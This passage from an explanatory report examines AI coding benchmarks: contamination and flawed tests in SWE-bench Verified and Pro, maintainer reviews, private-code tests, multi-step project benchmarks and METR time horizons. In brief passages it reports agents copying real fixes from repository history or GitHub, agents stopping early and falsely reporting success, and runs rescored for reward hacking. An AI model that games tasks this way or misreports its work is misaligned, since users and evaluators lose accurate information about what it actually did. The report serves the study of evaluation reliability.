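OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach, while another model judged how much their answers contained beyond what they had been given. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the new condition in one Django fix after seeing a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue text and the gold patch for the username task from its identifier alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

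### How a model can score above 84%

A model that scores 96.2% must have passed most of the tasks that the audit classed as flawed. There are 82 of these (59.4% of 138), so a model that failed them all could solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or just under 84%. A score of 96.2% means 481 solved tasks and 19 failures. Even if all 19 failures were among the flawed tasks, the model passed the other 63.

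So the flaws do not block every solution. OpenAI had called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and the sample included tasks that o3 solved on some attempts. If a test requires one particular detail, a model can still pass it by happening to include that detail.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how much such tests hold models back. They gave two strong models the issue and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models answered no. Among tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the sound ones. In Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. One of these tasks is to stop Django from crashing when someone enters an enormous year in a date field. The test requires the exact output "0-0-0", so it rejects a fix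 that stops the crash by returning what the user typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates.

The top 30 public submissions to the benchmark solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Their overall average was about 75%, well behind the leading models of late 2026. A model that failed only 19 tasks must have passed at least 98 of the 117 flagged ones, or 84%. Aggarwal and Hu suggest that the newer models may have met the unstated requirements by guessing the details, inferring them from the repository, or having memorized them in training.

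There is some evidence that agents can infer details a task leaves unstated. The two judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fair, and nearly all of the top submissions pass them. Agents often make the same choice as the original programmer, presumably because the surrounding code suggests it. A stronger model should be better at this, and the skill is useful in real projects, where new code has to fit in with old code.

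The evidence for memory is more direct. A model can pass one Django task only by adding a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on this task, reasoned that the parameter had appeared in Django "around 4.1 or 4.2". The model needed to remember only that name from the release notes, not the whole fix. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Later models have had more opportunity to see the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, almost two years after Verified came out.

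Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much familiarity helps. They first showed a model each issue piece by piece, without the code, and had experts check whether the model produced details it had not yet seen. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

They then disguised the repositories by rewording the issue, renaming files, functions and classes, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code near the fault without changing its behaviour. They left the fault and the tests unchanged. Scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points across four models, and renaming caused most of the drop. In one case an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

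The disguise might have made the tasks harder, so the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. Its score was 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, though 17.27% is only 19 tasks, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. The drop on the older tasks also doesn't separate memory of a particular task's answer from general knowledge of Django, which a model can gain from years of public code, as an experienced Django programmer does. Only remembered answers make the score misleading for somebody who works on Django, but both make it misleading for somebody whose code is private.

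Anthropic disputes that memorisation explains its models' progress. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote to the release of Claude Opus 4.7, where the company says the model's lead over its predecessor holds after it removes every problem that shows signs of memorisation. The post objects that Anthropic still published the higher score and did not identify the problems it had flagged.

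None of these studies separates guessing, inference and memory for the models that score 96%. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested smaller or older models. Their results do show that memory cannot account for most of the rise since 2023. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, an inexpensive model, solved 66.8% of the tasks when they were disguised and 72.8% when they were not. The last dozen points on Verified are much harder to interpret, and a difference of one or two points between leading models is almost no evidence of which one programs better.

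### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Overspecified tests lower scores, but SWE-bench has also had tests that check too little since the start, and these raise scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a re-analysis by Aleithan and colleagues of SWE-agent, an early agent that had solved about 12.5% of the tasks in 2024. Its score fell to about 4% once they discounted successes that depended on weak tests or on a solution already present in the task. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), the same researchers found that the issue or its comments contained the solution for about a third of successful patches.

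Verified removed some of these tasks but still has weak tests. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and found 26 tasks in Verified with too few tests. Of the patches that had passed those tasks, 15.7% were wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that scores are also inflated because the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

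Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for weak tests more aggressively. They found the lines of code that a fix affects and had a model write tests for any that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests, and added new tests to catch them. One task asks for a change to the way Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test uses a password that is already text, so it passed 25 patches that never convert the password. Those patches failed a stricter test that uses a number.

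The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed from the top 30 submissions, or about one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the test requirements in SWE-bench Verified that the issues did not justify, then re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed. About 61% passed, which would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions. They treat this as an upper limit because looser tests also let some wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

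The two corrections are of similar size and point in opposite directions, but they do not cancel out, because one applies to patches that passed and the other to patches that failed, and the balance differs from system to system. Both studies also relied on language models to write or edit tests, and such tests can be too strict or too lenient. A score of about 75% on Verified could reasonably be ten points too high or too low as a measure of the share of issues the system actually fixed.

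### SWE-bench Pro

In its February audit OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as a replacement. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The fixes are larger, averaging 107 lines across four files by Yu and colleagues' count. To reduce contamination, the designers chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They also added a list of requirements to each task to specify the names and formats that the tests expect.

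*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after the recommendation, describes an audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. For example, one task asks for a way to register on a forum with an invitation but no email address, and both of its tests supply an email address. In another task, the original project had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from that time, so only a wrong solution can pass.

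OpenAI reached a similar view five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. After agents examined each one in its repository, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each of the same tasks, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement.

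Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two.

The same arithmetic applies here as on Verified, except that tasks whose tests check too little have to be left out, because those tests don't stop a model from passing. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The other broken tasks make up 24.7%, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 75%. The best score was already five points higher. Some models must therefore have passed tasks with unfair tests or instructions, and they probably also passed some tasks with incomplete fixes.

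In February OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified, and no model could recite a whole gold patch. But *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that agents with ordinary command-line access could find the real fix in the repository's stored history or download it from GitHub. CAIS removed the history and blocked GitHub for its own tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark in mid-June because some models had copied solutions this way, according to The Decoder.

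CAIS also showed how much a score can depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with a plain command line and 50.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. OpenAI had reported 54.4%. Comparing scores published by different companies can therefore be misleading even when the tasks are the same.

Aggarwal and Hu describe an outside project that has since revised 102 of the public tasks in Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Their own method flagged 35% of the public set as overspecified, a higher rate than on Verified, though they had no known sound tasks from Pro to check the method on. A commenter on the LessWrong post who had audited the whole set said they had raised the problems in the benchmark's repository and received no reply.

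### Would maintainers merge the fixes?

A project may refuse a patch that passes fair tests because the patch is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or causes problems in code that the tests don't cover. METR asked four active maintainers, who make these decisions, from three of the projects in Verified: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing).

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from September 2025. The patches covered 95 tasks, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from a model. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

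The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although all of these had originally been merged. Standards change and reviewers differ, so METR expressed every model's result as a share of that 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores still averaged about 24 points below the benchmark's. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

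Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to a failure to fix the reported problem, and the mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches did not work properly. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Claude models.

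Human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise, while each model submitted one patch without feedback. METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on ability and expects better instructions to close part of it. The study favored the models in that maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests and METR removed leftover debugging files. The maintainers reviewed the patches without the automatic checks they normally rely on.

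METR found weak signs that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the benchmark's, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference largely disappears among models that were the best at their release. The evidence for the 24-point gap between the two scores is much stronger. However, that gap was measured on models that scored far below those of late 2026, and it may have changed since.

METR also showed maintainers some patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers would have merged a rejected patch for only one task. Based on the audits, one might expect more if nearly a quarter of the tasks have overspecified tests. But the sample is small and comes from three projects. The studies' standards also differ, since a patch can fix the reported fault, as Aggarwal and Hu require, and still not be good enough for a maintainer to merge.

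### Private company code

Companies can avoid much of the contamination problem by testing models on code that has never been public. Two such tests appeared in 2026. The companies that built them also ran them, and outsiders cannot check the code.

The data company Snowflake built SnowPR from 65 of its own merged pull requests, almost all from a single repository of 43 million lines, mostly Java and C++. It followed SWE-bench's method but selected tasks more strictly. In the largest search, simple rules narrowed one month's 13,965 changes to 4,218. A language model then ranked these by difficulty and testability, agents inspected 384, and 84 passed. People reviewed every task built from them. One check addresses a fault found in SWE-bench Verified by requiring the description to name every new class or method that the hidden tests use. The average fix changes 262 lines in four files, eight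 times as many lines as in SWE-bench.

Snowflake had expected 43 of the 65 tasks to be hard. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 in at least one of three attempts (a pass@3 score). Across the agents tested, 55% of attempts succeeded on tasks that involved both Java and C++, against 80% on tasks in Java alone. Snowflake sells a coding agent, Cortex Code, and the best agent was an internal version of it. But the same model reached a similar pass rate in two competitors' products, so the high score does not depend on Snowflake's software.

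Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests eight models on ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. Each model tried every task eight times, using its developer's own scaffold where one existed. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16.2%, compared with its listed score of 96.2% on Verified.

Ten tasks are too few for a precise score or a reliable ranking. Each model made eight attempts at each task, 80 in total, but repeated attempts at one task reveal little about how the model would do on others. Fable 5.1 had four more successful attempts than GPT-6 Astra.

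Private code cannot fully explain the large gap between the SnowPR and Real-SWE results, because both tests use it. Part of the gap arises because one test counts the best of three attempts and the other counts the average attempt. The tasks also give the model different amounts of information. SnowPR's instructions name the new classes and methods that its tests need, while Real-SWE's are short and leave the agent to discover the rest. In one Real-SWE task, the agent must correct the tax on a company's invoices. Each business on the platform handles tax in its own way, some customers are exempt, and the rates come from an outside service with separate test and live versions. The agent has to work out the rules from the code and the connected tools before changing anything. On this evidence, the best models can make a well-described change to an unfamiliar codebase most of the time, but they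 are much less reliable when they also have to find out what the change should be.

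## Building and extending whole programs

Current models can write programs of more than ten thousand lines without human help, but they seldom make a long series of changes to a project without leaving a bug behind. The same model solves 88% of the tasks on one benchmark of such work and 7% on another, largely because their designers choose, describe and grade the tasks differently.

### How these tests differ from single repairs

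The most obvious difference is length. The average fix in SWE-bench changes 33 lines. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 proposals for major changes to very large systems, like the one that gave Python a new parser. Developers changed about 5,500 lines on average to implement each proposal. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a single step can require writing a database server from scratch, for which the reference solution has 42,000 lines.

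The starting point differs too. In a repair, someone else has already designed the project's structure, whereas in the longer tests an agent often starts with an empty folder or code it wrote earlier, and has to build on its own design decisions.

SWE-bench reuses the tests that came with each original fix. That doesn't work for a whole program, because two correct versions may have no functions in common. So testers check the program from outside, through its commands, output or network messages. As on SWE-bench, most testers count a task as solved only if every check passes.

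Long tasks are also expensive to test. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many coding benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks, so a model may fail only because its budget ran out. One run on the MirrorCode benchmark lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. At such prices testers can afford few tasks and few repeats, which makes the scores less precise.

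### Rebuilding a program without its source

Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR and presented it in June 2026. It consists of 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for compression and cryptography. The model can run the original program on any input and see the output, but it cannot read the source code or go online. It also gets the documentation and some of the tests. It must write a program in a language the testers choose that prints exactly what the original prints.

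About a third of the tests are hidden. The model's program cannot secretly call the original, because scoring happens on a separate system that does not contain the original. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

The largest success Epoch AI describes is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. In 40-hour weeks that is 80 to 680 hours, which would make the model about 6 to 49 times faster.

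The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command for date annotations. MirrorCode requires a 100% pass rate, so the task still counts as unsolved, though Epoch AI reasonably calls the result near-perfect.

Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, while every model failed on the most complex programs. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, solving only simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Epoch AI has since removed the small programs from the leaderboard and now allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days, so comparing the original scores with the new ones doesn't show a trend.

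The programs are all open source, so the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs without such signs but failed to rebuild some that had them. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped the models.

A more important limit on generalizing the result is that the agent can settle any question about what the new program should do by running the original. If the documentation is unclear about empty files, the agent can give the original an empty file and see what happens. Programmers have this advantage when they move an old system to a new language, as in many of the large rewrites that companies report, but not when they build something new.

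*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage. An agent gets a written list of requirements, a description of the commands or functions that users will call, an empty workspace and two hours. It never sees the tests. The benchmark has only 17 programs, in six languages. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of them in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in a different scaffold, OpenCode. The two programs that GPT-6 Astra got wrong each passed at least 96% of the hidden tests.

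So the best models can also build a program from a document, at least when the document is precise and the program is fairly small. Memory may have helped here too, because the team deliberately took the first 11 programs from well-known projects that models have very likely seen. NL2Repo, an older benchmark of the same type, has 104 Python tasks. Its evaluators restore the original project's packaging files before running the tests, while in Zero2Repo the agent has to get those files right too.

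### Extending one's own code

Software that people use keeps changing, and none of these tests covers that. Multi-step SWE, published in November 2026, has 69 tasks, each of which gives an agent 5 to 15 successive requests on one codebase, for a total of 574. Each request is a substantial job with a limit of two to four hours, and the agent starts from the code it left after the previous one, including any mistakes.

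In one task, the agent starts from the specification of Lua 5.1, a small programming language. It writes a Lua interpreter (a program that runs Lua programs) in Java, then upgrades it version by version to Lua 5.5. Lua 5.3 made whole numbers a separate type of number, so 10/2 gives 5.0 where it used to give 5. An agent that built its interpreter around a single type of number then has to revise much of its own work while preserving all the behavior that didn't change in Lua 5.3.

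In other tasks the agent adds features release by release, moves an old web application to newer versions of its framework, or speeds up the slow routines of a library without changing their output. Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on every task and counted a run as solved only if it passed every step. The five best did as follows:

| Model | Steps passed | Runs solved | Tasks solved in at least one of four runs |
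|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |

With only 69 tasks, the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 11.6% to 25.7%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that it is the better model. Thirty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model, including 16 of the 20 version upgrades like the Lua one.

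Success depended more on the kind of work than on which of the top two models did it. Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of its runs on speeding up libraries but only 1.3% of its runs on version upgrades. Some failed steps in the library tasks may still have produced good code, because the agent has to beat the speedup achieved by the benchmark's own solution. Agents rarely failed for lack of time. They usually stopped early and reported success.

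The audits of SWE-bench raise the question of whether these tests are fair. Unfair tests are a greater danger here because a single one spoils a whole chain. If one step in fifty had such a fault, about 15% of chains of average length would contain at least one. Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent this by drawing the instructions and the tests from the same public material, such as the official Lua test suite, and by having experienced engineers review each task twice. Every step also has a reference solution that passes, which shows that passing is possible but not that the tests accept other correct solutions. This doubt doesn't apply to the 31 tasks that some model solved, but a few of the other 38 may be faulty.

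### Why the step rates do not multiply

It is tempting to treat a long project as a series of coin tosses. If each of n steps succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect run would be pⁿ. The average task has 8.3 steps and Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of its runs, so

p = 0.185^(1/8.3) ≈ 0.82

Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps, compared with the roughly 82% this reasoning implies. If steps were independent and each had a 56.8% chance of passing, the share of perfect runs would be 0.568^8.3, or just under 1%. Opus 5.5's actual share was about twenty times higher.

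The calculation fails because successful steps cluster in the same runs. For example, if half of all steps pass across ten runs of eight steps each, and the passes are scattered at random, there will probably be no perfect run. But the same number of passes would make half of the runs perfect if five runs passed every step and the other five failed every step.

Some of the clustering happens within a run. Across all nine models, a step succeeded 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one. The design makes this likely because most steps include tests of earlier behaviour. An unrepaired fault from the second step can therefore also make the third, fourth and fifth fail.

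This cannot be the whole explanation. The models passed an average of 40.7% of steps in the first fifth of a task, and 70.2% of steps that followed a pass. If the first step succeeded at the first rate and every later step at the second, a run of average length would be perfect about 3% of the time. The nine models' runs were perfect 8.7% of the time on average.

Most of the remainder probably comes from differences between tasks and between models. Opus 5.5's repeated attempts show how uneven the tasks are. If it had the same 18.5% chance of solving every task, it would have solved 56% of them at least once in four tries, but it solved only 31.9%. Its 51 perfect runs fell on 22 tasks, so it finished some projects fairly reliably and failed every attempt at many others.

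Failures also come earlier than they would if every step had the same independent chance of success. At 82% per step, roughly three quarters of runs would still be faultless during the first fifth of a task. For Opus 5.5, 54.7% of runs were faultless at that stage, and the share fell to 19.2% by the last fifth. Many tasks start with the largest job, such as writing a complete PHP interpreter, and a good part of the low final score comes from failing to get that first version entirely right.

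It is therefore still unclear how much the agent's own earlier code worsens its later results. Giving agents a correct codebase at the start of each step would test this, and Zeng and colleagues list that experiment as future work. Until someone runs it, the 82% is a poor basis for predicting how models would do on projects of 20 or 50 steps.

### Requests that had already gone badly

The tasks in Multi-step SWE follow the histories of public projects, while those in Co-Design Bench come from what people ask of coding agents. Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities released Co-Design Bench in October 2026. As AI Founders' *Your Coding Agent Is 70% Done and 26% Finished* (2026) describes, they took 26,314 real coding sessions, extracted 37,463 separate requests to change an existing application, and kept 273 of them.

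Experts wrote 2,331 acceptance criteria for the 273 tasks, about 8.5 per task, and the agent never sees them. According to Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), the graders open the changed application in a browser and also inspect the code. A second checker then reviews the favourable verdicts to catch changes that look right on screen but do nothing.

GPT-6 Astra came first of ten models, meeting 69.9% of the criteria on average and completing 26.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 met 66.1% of the criteria but completed only 18.3% of the tasks. Grok 4.6 came last, with 51.1% of the criteria and 6.6% of the tasks. Menow's *Créer une application avec l’IA* gives examples of how a missing piece can affect a user: a button that does nothing, or a price that changes in a table while the total below it stays the same.

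Successes and failures on the criteria cluster by task, as they did for the steps. If GPT-6 Astra had a 69.9% chance of meeting each of 8.5 independent criteria per task, it would have completed about 5% of the tasks. It completed five times as many, presumably because all the criteria were easy in some requests.

Success rates were much lower for larger changes. GPT-6 Astra completed 41% of the local edits, where the request might include a screenshot or a recording, and 17.9% of the edits that had to be coordinated across a whole repository. All ten models did worse on repository edits that mixed three or four kinds of change, such as layout and interaction, than on those with one or two.

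The team drew the tasks from sessions in which users had visibly struggled with earlier agents, for instance by rewording a request several times or undoing the agent's work by hand. The agent also got only one request and no reply, whereas users can normally look at a result and ask for a correction, as Menow notes. The results therefore don't show that coding agents fail three out of four ordinary requests.

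### What grading and task selection do to a score

On almost every benchmark of this kind, models do part of the work more often than they finish it. On LoLBench, Claude Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the tests for the new behaviour but fully resolved only 14% of the proposals. After its changes, 73% of the tests that had passed before still passed, though one broken build can make many tests fail at once.

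LoopsBench contains 112 projects, each split into small units, some of which depend on others. *LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53% on a partial-credit measure and resolved 25% of the projects when an outer program sent it back to unfinished work. Without that program, it resolved 17%.

The choice of grading measure alone can change a score severalfold. In Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, agents extend a program through a series of checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra passed 69% of the checkpoints on the most lenient of three measures, 32% on the middle one and 16% on the strictest, which includes rerunning all the earlier tests. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the strictest measure and narrowly lost to it on the other two.

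There are good reasons to give partial credit. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 change requests for projects they knew well, each with a weighted list of criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Four weaker models scored between 32% and 40% but earned full marks on only 1% to 4% of their runs, so a pass-or-fail score would have barely distinguished them. The graders cap the score when a change misses an essential requirement, so that bad changes don't earn too much partial credit.

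The argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that someone has to find the remaining faults. Of the 121 failed submissions that Yang and colleagues could grade in full, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. Someone who is going to test a program anyway may be content with that. But users don't have the hidden tests, and one who knows that 5% of a program is wrong still has to work out which 5%. AI Founders adds that average scores give credit for the easy parts of a request. For work that nobody will check, the all-or-nothing score is more relevant.

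The choice of tasks affects scores at least as much as the grading does. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE to be difficult for current models. They compare the benchmark with DeepSWE, which also uses original tasks in real codebases but grades them pass or fail. On DeepSWE, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash all score between 71% and 72%. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the DeepSeek model scores less than half of that, despite more generous grading. Picking hard tasks separates the models again, but it also makes the score a poor guide to how often they fail at ordinary work.

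AI Central's *Convergent Evolution* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%.

| Benchmark | What counts as a success | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2Repo | A small program that passes every hidden test | 88% (15 of 17) | Yang and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A finished command-line task | 57.9% | AI Central |
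| Co-Design Bench | An edit that meets every criterion | 26.4% | AI Founders |
| SlopCode Bench | A checkpoint that also passes all earlier tests | 16.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Multi-step SWE | A chain of 5 to 15 steps with no failure | 6.9% | Zeng and colleagues |

Every row in this table uses strict grading, so strictness can't explain the spread. The tasks at the top are self-contained and precisely described, while those at the bottom require the model to preserve existing behaviour through a series of changes. The scaffold also accounts for some of the differences. On Co-Design Bench's repository edits, one Qwen model met 74.9% of the criteria in OpenCode and 56.0% in the scaffold built for Qwen models.

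Two experiments suggest that agents fail only partly because they don't know exactly what to build. Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of the files to change and the interfaces to provide, both taken from the human solution. The agents' success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, but the best agent still resolved only 34% of the proposals.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) put agents in a simulated company where they had to get the requirements from 26 colleagues and their records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Two models, one of them GPT-6 Astra, passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests when they were given the full requirements at the start, but they completed no more assignments.

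## Tasks timed against human experts

Scores of 88% on one benchmark and 7% on another give little idea of how large a job a model can do. METR's time horizon measures this by how long a skilled person would need for the job, a unit that applies to any task. By this measure, the best models went from tasks of about 30 seconds in 2022 to about a working week in November 2026. The growth rate has held up well under reanalysis, but the figure for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks whose results a computer can check.

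### Timing the people and running the models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a programmer up to 30 seconds. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours. A program scores every task.

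| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |

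METR starts by timing people. For the HCAST tasks, it hired professionals averaging about five years of relevant experience, had them work in the same computer environment as the models, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks had no usable success, so the researchers estimated their lengths.

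METR runs each model on every task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, the model has to reach a human-level threshold to succeed. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that several versions of one crossword puzzle don't dominate the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them if necessary.

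### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success p from the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

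Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success (successes per failure) are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 over four doublings of task length, so on the fitted curve they halve with each doubling (β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69).

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
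|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had almost the same values, 59 and 15 minutes. Real data points scatter around the curve.

On the example curve, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not publish horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the estimate.

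The curve is consistent with more than one explanation of how models fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, so the prediction is roughly right. But the same kind of curve would appear if agents made no random mistakes and longer tasks were just more often beyond their ability. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) therefore argues that only repeated runs of the same task can reveal the risk of failure within a task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, also treats the curve as a convenient summary with no mechanism behind it.

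When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may therefore succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others. Successes also clustered by task in Multi-step SWE.

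### Seven months, then about four

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days.

The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon because most of the error in the horizon estimates is shared across models. If METR chose tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon would be overestimated, but the slope of the trend line would stay about the same.

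There were early signs of a faster pace. The doubling time was 104 days for the 2024 models alone, though they were too few for a firm conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified it was about 70 days, but that benchmark's human times are engineers' guesses, which were too low for the easiest tasks. This makes the weaker models' time horizons look too short, and so makes later growth look faster than it was.

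In January 2026 METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because an instruction was confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the others would take.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
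|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (using old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

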